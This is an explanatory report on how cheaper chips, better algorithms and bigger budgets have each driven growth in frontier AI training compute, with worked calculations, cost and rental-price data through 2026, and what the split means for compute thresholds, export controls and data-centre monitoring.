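# Cheaper compute, better algorithms or bigger budgets: what drives frontier AI, and what it means for governance

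## How do cheaper compute, better algorithms and bigger budgets combine?

Today's most capable AI models are large neural networks. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, images and other data, using thousands of specialised chips to adjust the models' parameters, the internal numbers that determine their outputs, until those outputs improve. Compute means both the computation this takes and the chips that supply it. Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, have improved for three broad reasons: chips give more computation per dollar, better algorithms and data have reduced the computation needed for a given result, and developers have raised their budgets.

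Which of these dominates matters to regulators. If growing budgets drive progress, the frontier stays with the few companies that can pay, and they need data centres large enough for a government to find. Cheaper chips and better algorithms lower costs for everyone, so many developers can eventually afford abilities that only the richest had at first. The balance also affects how well restrictions on hardware work. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), limits on access to advanced chips could meaningfully slow AI development if new algorithms need a matching increase in compute, but may do far less if better algorithms can bring substantial progress on limited hardware.

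### The computation in a training run

Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed, the number of FLOP it can perform each second.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. In post-training, the developer refines it with narrower datasets and with rewards for good answers. For either stage, four quantities give the compute:

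C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the average fraction of that peak that the chips reach. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain parts of the EU's AI Act, suggest this method as one of two that developers may use. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates it at around 30–50% for large runs.

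Two of the Commission's worked examples apply the formula. An image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak speed of about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 50% utilisation, that comes to 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5, or roughly 10²³ FLOP. A language model took 370,000 chip-hours on the newer H100, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and used about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at the same utilisation. The language model used less than twice as many chip-hours as the image generator but about six times as much compute, because its chips were faster.

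Outsiders who do not know a developer's hardware can often estimate the same total from the model's size and the amount of training data. For large language models of the standard design, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The European Commission lets developers choose their method, provided the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

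Estimates also depend on what they count. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the common convention, which counts only the compute used to train the final version of a system. The Commission also counts the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic data, including discarded samples, but excludes failed experiments and exploratory research. It also excludes the training of any stronger model whose outputs the new one learns from, a technique called distillation. A developer's total research compute can therefore be much larger than the compute for its final training run, and the estimate for a distilled model can understate the compute behind it.

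### From dollars to effective compute

Suppose that one chip costs p dollars per second, either in rent or as a share of its purchase price. A developer that runs N chips for L seconds then spends N × L × p dollars, leaving aside staff and other costs. Dividing the compute formula by this amount gives H × U / p, the FLOP bought per dollar, or price-performance. Training compute is therefore dollars spent times FLOP per dollar. A bigger budget pays for more chips or longer runs, and faster, cheaper or better-used chips provide more FLOP per dollar.

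Algorithms need a different kind of measurement, because a better algorithm achieves more with the same number of operations. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the FLOP that later designs needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. If a new design needs a quarter of AlexNet's compute, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. Better data can have the same effect as a better design, so Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress".

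Multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year gives effective compute. The three factors then fit into one identity:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency has no units and equals 1 in the base year. Effective compute is the training compute a developer would have needed to get the same model with base-year methods. Hernandez and Brown imagined scaling up the models of 2012 with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The quantity is a counterfactual, since nobody trained those scaled-up models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a study of AI systems that do AI research, uses "effective compute" to mean the research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply by running trained models, not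 training compute.

The factors multiply because each acts on the output of the one before. Twice the money at the same prices buys twice the FLOP, and if each FLOP does four times the work, the result is eight times the effective compute. Simple addition cannot divide such growth between its causes, as an example with invented numbers shows. A developer spends $10 million on one model and, some years later, $80 million on its successor. Over the same period, FLOP per dollar doubles and algorithmic efficiency rises fourfold.

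| Factor | First model | Successor | Growth | Doublings | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent | $10 million | $80 million | 8× | 3 | 50% |
| FLOP per dollar | 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 2× | 1 | 17% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 4 | 4× | 2 | 33% |
| Effective compute | 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁶ | 64× | 6 | 100% |

Effective compute has grown by 63 × 10²⁵. If we raise the budget first and the other factors afterwards, the extra money adds 7 × 10²⁵, about 11% of the total. If we raise it last, the same money adds 56 × 10²⁵, about 89%. The example gives no reason to prefer either order. Logarithms remove the problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The budget contributes three of the six doublings in any order, so it gets half the credit. In general, a factor's share is the logarithm of the multiple by which it grew, divided by the logarithm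 of the multiple by which effective compute grew.

Training compute, the product of the first two rows, rose 16-fold in this example, from 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An official who looked only at that number would miss a further fourfold gain from better algorithms.

The identity holds exactly only if a better algorithm is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made that assumption explicit. They started from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a model's prediction error L falls as it grows:

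L = E + A / P^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms shrink as parameters P and training data D increase. Ho and colleagues treated each year of algorithmic progress as if it multiplied P and D by constant factors. Since training compute is about 6PD, the gain in effective compute is the gain in effective parameters times the gain in effective data. They also tried versions in which the exponents α and β changed over time, so that better algorithms helped more at larger scale. These versions predicted held-out results almost as well, so the data could not clearly show whether the benefit of better algorithms depends on scale.

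Later experiments give more reason to doubt that the three factors are independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer's advantage was equivalent to 6.3 times as much compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. These runs are tiny by current standards, so the figures may not carry over to the frontier. But if the pattern holds, part of what looks like algorithmic progress appears only because somebody paid for a larger run. The identity is still useful for accounting, but it cannot show what would have happened to one factor if another had stood still.

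Effective compute also covers only training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since early 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, when a model works through a problem at length before answering. Two models with equal effective compute can therefore perform quite differently if one has longer to work.

### Reaching a capability first, and reaching it for less

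AI progress can be frontier progress, in which a developer reaches a capability that no model had before, or catch-up, in which other developers reach an existing capability at lower cost. The three factors contribute differently to each.

In the invented example, all three together raised the frontier from 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁶ of effective compute. A latecomer can now match the first model for $1.25 million instead of $10 million, because chips are twice as good per dollar and algorithms are four times as efficient. The growth in the leader's budget does not affect this cost. A developer that still spends $10 million gets eight times the effective compute it had before, but only an eighth of the leader's.

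In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call the falling cost of a given capability the access effect, and the rising capability that a fixed budget can buy the performance effect. They argue that both happen at once. If everyone gets the same chips and algorithms, capabilities spread to smaller developers, while the largest investors keep their lead and tend to reach new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. The lead narrows where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that a larger budget could barely improve them.

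Data on real models fit this division fairly well. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied how the scores of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 related to their training compute, release period and developer. The scores came from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They converted the scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between a score and its distance from 100%, so that the contributions add up.

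Between the best early model, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best late one, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the score rose by 2.5 on this scale. Extra compute added 2.9, algorithmic progress across the industry added 0.7, and the developers' own techniques added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's relatively poor use of its compute subtracted 1.3. By contrast, the smallest models from major developers that could pass a fixed, modest score used less compute over time. That alone would have lowered their score by 1.4, but industry-wide algorithmic progress and the developers' own techniques made up the loss in about equal parts.

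These results deserve some caution. The compute figures for several closed models are outside estimates, although the pattern held when the researchers dropped those models. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. When they added ten back, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Their compute term combines dollars with FLOP per dollar, so it can't be used to separate the effect of bigger budgets from that of cheaper compute.

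Hernandez and Brown give a further reason to suspect that measured efficiency gains understate the contribution of algorithms at the frontier. Efficiency is easiest to measure on old capabilities, because someone has already trained an older system to that level. When a capability is new, the comparison would require training an older method at a scale nobody would pay for, so lists of falling training costs leave out the saving. Hernandez and Brown guess that DQN, a game-playing system from 2013, could easily have needed a thousand times more compute, or more still, to play Go as well as AlphaGo did.

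Smaller developers can also catch up through distillation, saving much of the compute by training their models on the outputs of a stronger one. Because the stronger model must already exist, distillation spreads capabilities faster but does not directly advance the frontier.

### Why regulators watch compute

Compute is the easiest AI input for a government to control. Chips are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models at almost no cost. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and that officials can measure compute and deny people access to it. A handful of companies also dominate key steps in designing and making the chips. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the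 EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add that developers can estimate training compute before a run, and that it correlates with cost, so rules based on it mainly affect well-funded companies.

Governments have three main tools here: compute thresholds, export controls and monitoring of data centres. A compute threshold is a legal line, usually in FLOP, above which a model or its developer has extra duties; the EU's AI Act has one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to certain countries, which makes each FLOP more expensive there or limits how many a developer can buy. Officials who monitor data centres try to learn who has large numbers of chips and what they run on them, for example through a chip registry or reports from cloud companies. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), monitoring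 has to cover a growing amount of compute, or a large amount from the start, because better chips and algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability.

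## How fast is compute getting cheaper?

Price-performance depends on whether a developer buys chips or rents them by the hour. Buyers got considerably more compute per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, but hourly rental prices rose in 2026.

### What the average dollar bought

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the performance a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, or a doubling time of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

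The estimate covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, the researchers combined each chip's peak performance, price and unit sales.

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

Both sums include every chip sold in that quarter, so the result is an average that weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. Google's TPU v6e offered more than two and a half times the average performance per dollar at the end of 2025, but it accounted for less than 3% of that quarter's spending.

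Chips calculate faster with short numbers than with long ones. To put these speeds on one scale, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, which gives bit-operations per second. The H100 reaches its peak speed with 16-bit numbers, which works out to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, that is 6.1 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar. The average dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second in early 2023 and about 1.4 × 10¹² by the end of 2025.

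All of these figures are in constant 2025 dollars. Without the adjustment for inflation, growth comes to 45% a year.

The prices are the weakest input. Most chips have no public list price, so Epoch AI estimates prices from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of large orders. It uses a single price for each chip over the whole period, except for the H100, whose price it lowers from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Its estimates therefore leave out later discounts on other chips.

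Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. Epoch AI prices these chips at what the companies pay their manufacturers, whereas Nvidia's price includes its profit margin. This makes Google's and Amazon's chips look better value than an outside buyer would find them. The confidence interval reflects the scatter between the twelve quarters, so it does not cover this kind of error. The prices also exclude everything beyond the chip or its module, such as the rest of the server, the building and the electricity.

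### Progress in spurts

The 49% figure averages a slow period and a fast one. Price-performance grew only about 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Applying the formula to Epoch AI's quarterly figures shows that the average closely followed that switch.

| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Blackwell's share of spending | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) |
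|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 (Q1) | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Mid-2024 (Q2) | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 (Q4) | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Mid-2025 (Q2) | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 (Q4) | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

Compute got cheaper mostly because Nvidia released a better chip and buyers switched to it. Price cuts on existing chips contributed very little. Over the same three years, the H100's performance per dollar rose by a quarter, partly because inflation reduced the real value of its price. Because most of the gain came with a new chip, a forecast that extends the 49% smoothly into the future will be too high in some years and too low in others.

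The estimate also depends on the starting point. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year, because chips outside Nvidia's main lines made up almost a third of the small early-2023 market and raised its average compute per dollar. That is still within Epoch AI's interval, but nearer the bottom.

A comparison over a much longer period gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times the performance per dollar, or an improvement of just under 50% a year over nine years, although this compares only two chips.

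Epoch AI's earlier estimate was lower. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) put the rate at about 30%, which doubles price-performance every 2.6 years. That estimate dates from October 2024, when Blackwell chips had only begun to sell. After five years, a dollar buys 3.7 times as much compute at 30% a year and 7.3 times as much at 49%. The newer figure is the better guide to 2023–2025, but it covers only twelve quarters, including one big jump, so it is limited evidence about the next decade.

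### What peak specifications miss

Epoch AI's estimate uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, so it does not account for which number format a developer can use or the time chips spend waiting for memory and for each other.

How much faster a new chip is depends considerably on the number format. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 GB300 chips can perform 1.08 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on 4-bit numbers. That is 6 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second per chip, about 3.8 times as many as the H100. On 8-bit numbers, the GB300 is only about 2.5 times as fast as the H100. A developer whose model needs 8-bit numbers therefore gets about a third less performance from the GB300 than the bit-operation count suggests.

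Memory matters most in inference, which means running a trained model. In the first stage, prefill, the chips process the user's whole input at once. In the second, decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time, and for each token they must read the model's parameters from memory again. Epoch AI approximates the length of each stage as the time needed for the arithmetic or for moving the data, whichever is longer.

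Its worked example is Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) with about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes in 4-bit form. A rack of 72 GB200 chips reads 576 terabytes per second from its high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, so one pass through the parameters takes about 0.87 milliseconds. All the users in a batch share that pass. With inputs of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, the rack needs around 870 users at once before arithmetic speed, not memory speed, becomes the limit. With fewer users, the processors sit idle part of the time, and a chip with more FLOP/s but the same memory speed would be no faster.

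Chips in real systems fall well short of their specifications. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 benchmark runs, it found that they reached about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory bandwidth. This lowered its estimate for one GB200 rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

A price-performance series based on FLOP/s misses some improvements to memory. *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a reference page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and the later H200 with 141 gigabytes and 4.8 terabytes per second. Epoch AI's sales data combine the two chips, so its 49% estimate uses the H100's specifications for both.

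The shortfall is largest for agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps and keeps returning to what it has already read. SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations fill up high-bandwidth memory, so operators must move stored context between chips or out to slower memory. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) built an index for Epoch AI that captures this by accounting for memory and the links between chips.

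Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that on that index the GB300 has roughly 25 times the agentic inference capacity of an H100, compared with the 2.5-fold gain in 8-bit speed. Links between chips account for part of the difference. Racks that join 72 GB300s have about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of B300 servers, which use the same silicon but join only eight chips.

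*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) applies the index to chip sales. It finds that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit compute capacity supported almost 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. The 4.6-fold and 2.6-fold figures include the effect of selling more chips, so neither is a price trend. Both are also modelled, and the results depend on the model used. In May 2026, Epoch AI had estimated that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, in line with compute.

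Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, shows a similar split between training and inference. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to twice the performance in standard training tests, but more than ten times the throughput per watt in agentic inference. Nvidia selected these results itself, and they measure different things, but they suggest that chip designers are now gaining more on inference than on training.

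Operators can also get more out of hardware they already have. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the companies WEKA and Nebius in which one server with eight B300 chips handled 512 coding sessions for eight hours. Adding a shared store for past context raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier calculations.

Peak FLOP/s is a better guide for training runs, because training processes many tokens in parallel, much as prefill does. The 49% estimate is therefore best read as a rough measure of how quickly training compute gets cheaper. It is probably too low for inference, especially for agents.

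### Why rents rose in 2026

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies instead of buying them, and the rent depends on demand that month. Data from the tracking firms Silicon Data and Ramp show that rental prices for graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells, climbed during 2026, while the prices AI companies charge per token fell (Phillips 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*).

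Estimates of the rise in GPU rental prices differ. Ornn, which publishes rental price indices, recorded an increase for Nvidia's B200 from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in the three months to early December, or about 40%. SemiAnalysis recorded only a mild increase over the same period. Both estimates appear in CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

Older chips show the same problem. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Estimating the cost of a training run from advertised prices would overstate it by more than a quarter.

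Demand is the simplest explanation for the rise in rents. In May, Epoch AI estimated that token use was growing around tenfold a year, about three times as fast as inference capacity, and warned of a coming shortage. The demand figures were rough, since they came from Google's traffic and one estimate of worldwide use. Rents then rose, much as one would expect in a shortage.

Manufacturers could not respond quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory and processor in one unit), rather than the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025. Memory was still the bottleneck in October 2026, when *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) used projected memory shipments to estimate how many chips the industry could make.

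Scarcity also lets sellers keep wide margins. Nvidia earns a relatively high margin on each chip, and cloud companies must recover that from their customers. CFi.CN reports that a cloud company can cover the cost of its chips with about nine months of rent. In an open market, such a short payback should attract competitors and bring rents down, but competitors need chips too. Phillips adds that rising borrowing costs and local opposition to data centres are likely to make AI more expensive to provide.

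In late November, there were signs that chip rental prices were starting to fall. SpaceX, which owns some of the largest AI data centres and rents out part of their capacity, cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh also reports that Anthropic had returned rented chips, and that new limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad could free up more. Brokers told The Information that some AI developers had rented servers they did not need.

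However, rental prices had not clearly begun to fall across the market. In the week to 28 November, the B300 fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour, but the B200 rose 4.7% to $9.52, and the H100 and H200 also rose (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026). CFi.CN describes a small, one-off dip in on-demand prices after a regulatory change, but otherwise steady rents.

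Part of the confusion may come from treating all rented chips as one product. In early December Elon Musk said rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast links and falling for smaller ones without them. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026), customers who wanted at least 1,024 linked GPUs could not find enough even at a premium. Musk runs SpaceX and has an interest in high rents for large clusters, so the claim needs support from price data. If true, it would explain why some sellers were cutting prices while the indices held up.

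### Cheaper for whom?

A modest training run of 10²⁴ FLOP shows the gap between owning and renting chips. At 40% utilisation, the run takes about 700,000 H100-hours. Renting the chips would cost roughly $1.9 million at October's transaction price, or $2.5 million at the advertised price. If a developer instead bought them for $26,000 each and kept them busy for four years, the run's share of the purchase price would be about $0.5 million. Servers, power, buildings and staff would add a good deal to that, but higher rents would not.

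Rental prices also matter to companies that own their chips. An H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour earns back its purchase price in about 13 months if it is never idle, and a company that uses the chip for its own research gives up that income. Rising rents therefore increase the opportunity cost of the research, even though the company's bills stay the same. A company that needs all its chips for its own models may still care more about its bills, and by that measure the gains of 2023–2025 were intact at the end of 2026.

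Whether compute got cheaper for renters depended on what they used it for. A B300 cost about four times as much per hour in late November as an H100 had in October. Its 8-bit speed is roughly 2.5 times the H100's, so a customer paying for raw arithmetic got almost 40% less per dollar from the newer chip. For agentic inference, Epoch AI's index implies that a B300 does about 13 times the work of an H100, or more than three times as much per dollar. These ratios are approximate because the two rents come from different months and different data, but the gap between the ratios is too large to be explained by that.

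In late 2026, the falling cost of compute helped smaller developers mainly when they wanted to run a model that someone else had trained. It helped them less with training a large model, because they are more likely to rent hardware than own it, training benefits less than inference from better memory and links, and the large, fast clusters that big runs need were the hardest to get.

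## How much training compute has been bought with bigger budgets?

Bigger budgets explain most of the growth in training compute, probably about three-quarters of it on a log scale, and cheaper compute explains the rest. Epoch AI's current trends imply a split of 78% to 22%, while other data imply a budget share between about 60% and a little over 80%. Developers rarely publish what they spend on a model, so all of these figures rely on outside estimates of what individual training runs cost.

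### Putting a price on a training run

A developer that buys chips still owns them when the run ends, so it would be wrong to charge the whole purchase price to one model. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, charged each final training run only for the value its hardware lost while the run lasted. Chips lose value mainly because better ones come out. The researchers therefore set the rate of loss equal to the growth in price-performance, which they put at a factor of 1.38 a year, so hardware loses about 28% of its value in a year. This gives the amortised cost:

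amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start of the run × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the natural logarithm of 1.38. To get the value per chip, Cottier and colleagues multiply the chip's price by about 1.64 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers.

Suppose a chip costs $10,000, or about $20,200 with its share of the server and network. If a training run starts a year after the chip went on sale, the hardware is worth $14,600 and loses about 54 cents of that value per chip-hour. Electricity adds about 5 cents an hour, assuming the chip and its share of the server can draw 0.8 kilowatts and run at 75% of that, and the data centre needs 10% extra power for cooling and pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ten million chip-hours would then cost about $5.9 million. In the models Cottier and colleagues studied, chips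 made up 44% of the cost on average, the rest of the server 29%, the network 17% and energy 9%.

Google does not sell its own chips, called TPUs, so they have no purchase price. The researchers estimated one by taking the geometric mean of a low estimate of the manufacturing cost and the price of a GPU with similar performance. This gave about $5,000 per chip for every generation.

Their second, simpler method multiplies chip-hours by a cloud company's rental price. Large customers negotiate discounts, so the researchers normally used the price for a three-year commitment. Even so, this method gave costs about twice as high on average as the first, because most frontier developers own their chips or have private deals with a cloud company.

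Very few developers have published both their chip use and their costs, which makes the methods hard to test. Meta's logbook for its language model OPT-175B implies a cost of $1.98 million, while the cloud method gives $1.5 million and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, the project's budget and energy records imply about $1.2 million, which is between the two methods' estimates for that model. Cottier and colleagues think the true amortised cost could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4 times their estimate for a model trained on GPUs, and from 0.2 to 5 times for one trained on TPUs. Growth rates are more reliable, since an error that affects every model by the same factor cancels out.

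An amortised cost is also a poor guide to the cost of entry. GPT-4's final training run cost OpenAI an estimated $40 million by this method, but the hardware it ran on cost about $800 million to buy.

### Growth in cost and compute

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. They used 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Estimating costs from cloud rental prices gave 2.5-fold growth, and dropping the models trained on TPUs raised the amortised figure to about threefold. Changing the depreciation rate did not significantly affect the growth rate. The researchers expected a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027 if the trend continued from GPT-4.

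Costs have since risen at least as fast. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost about $500 million in 2023 dollars. If costs had grown 2.4-fold a year from GPT-4, the figure would have been about $300 million. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, now shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year.

The training compute of frontier language models has grown faster still. It has risen fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to the same dashboard. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the annual rate is four- to sixfold.

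Estimates of how fast training compute has grown depend on the models and dates included. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable language models had grown 9.5-fold a year since 2017, largely because they started small. Around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, language models caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds, and growth among the biggest language models slowed to about fivefold a year. For frontier models of all kinds, growth since 2018 was about 4.2-fold a year, or 3.3-fold if the analysis included two versions of the Go-playing system AlphaGo, which had used exceptional amounts of compute to simulate games.

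Grok 4 came out after the study, so it can be used to test these rates. At four- to fivefold growth a year from GPT-3, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used between 3.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within that range.

### Dividing the growth between budgets and prices

If compute grows fivefold a year and its cost grows 3.5-fold, each dollar buys 5 / 3.5 = 1.43 times as much compute as it did the year before. Bigger budgets then account for log 3.5 / log 5, or 78%, of the growth, and cheaper compute accounts for the other 22%.

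The two series cover different models and years, so the split is only approximate. If compute grew fourfold a year, budgets would account for 90% of the growth; if it grew sixfold, they would account for 70%. The implied gain in compute per dollar, 43% a year, does at least fall between Epoch AI's two estimates of chip price-performance growth, 30% and 49%. Pairing fivefold compute growth with the older cost trend of 2.4-fold would mean that compute per dollar doubled every year, which is faster than either estimate.

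Comparing cost and compute for the same models avoids the mismatch. Epoch AI's estimates for four well-known models allow this.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost (2023 dollars) | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
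| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 1,600-fold and its cost grew 250-fold. On a log scale, bigger budgets therefore account for 75% of the growth in compute. The rest came from FLOP per dollar, which rose 1.44-fold a year, almost exactly the rate the dashboard implies. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, bigger budgets account for 80% of the growth. Epoch AI rounds these costs to one significant figure, which could shift the percentages by several points.

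Starting from Gemini 1.0 Ultra gives a very different answer. Between that model and Grok 4, compute grew tenfold but cost grew 17-fold, so compute seems to have become more expensive. This is mainly because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at roughly cost, whereas xAI paid Nvidia's full price. Whose chips a developer uses can affect the price of compute more than two years of hardware progress.

Budgets account for a smaller share of compute growth in older data. Comparing the 2.4-fold yearly growth in cost with compute growth of about 4.2-fold a year since 2018 gives a share of 61%, although these series don't match exactly either. Part of the difference may come from a one-time saving, as developers typically trained with 32-bit numbers before 2019 and later switched to faster 16-bit formats.

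The split also shows how quickly a developer with a constant budget falls behind. With compute per dollar growing 1.43-fold a year, the same budget buys about six times as much compute after five years, while frontier developers would increase their compute about 3,000-fold. Cottier and colleagues point out that having only a few frontier developers might make it easier for them to agree on safety measures, but would leave the public with little say over a powerful technology.

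### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI has also divided compute growth into physical causes, without using prices. It fitted separate exponential trends to the number of chips, the length of the training run and the peak speed of each chip, using 63 models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at the time. The shares below are calculated from the logarithms of the growth rates.

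| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

Growth in the number of chips comes almost entirely from extra spending. Twice as many chips cost twice as much, or slightly more when the cluster grows past about 4,000 chips and needs another layer of network switches.

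The extra compute from longer training runs also comes mostly from higher spending. A developer that rents chips pays for every hour, and the amortised cost of owned chips rises in proportion to chip-hours. If a developer's chips would otherwise be idle, a longer run costs it little beyond electricity, but frontier developers usually have other uses for them. Unlike a bigger cluster, a longer run requires no extra money up front.

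Hardware costs and run lengths give another way to estimate how fast training costs have grown. According to Epoch AI, the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputers has risen 1.9-fold a year since 2019. If runs also became 1.53 times as long each year, the cost of a run on such a machine grew about 2.9-fold a year. That is between the older estimate of 2.4-fold and the current one of 3.5-fold.

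Faster chips are harder to classify because they also cost more. Measured in logarithms, about a third of the speed increase from Nvidia's P100 of 2016 to its GB300 came with higher prices, and the other two-thirds came from more performance per dollar. By that ratio, about 9 points of the 27% of compute growth that the table attributes to faster chips count as spending. Adding the 73% from more chips and longer runs, bigger budgets account for about 82% of compute growth.

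That is close to the 78% from the dollar figures, but some of the agreement may be luck, because the physical data start two years earlier and cover other kinds of models as well as language models, and the price comparison uses only two chips.

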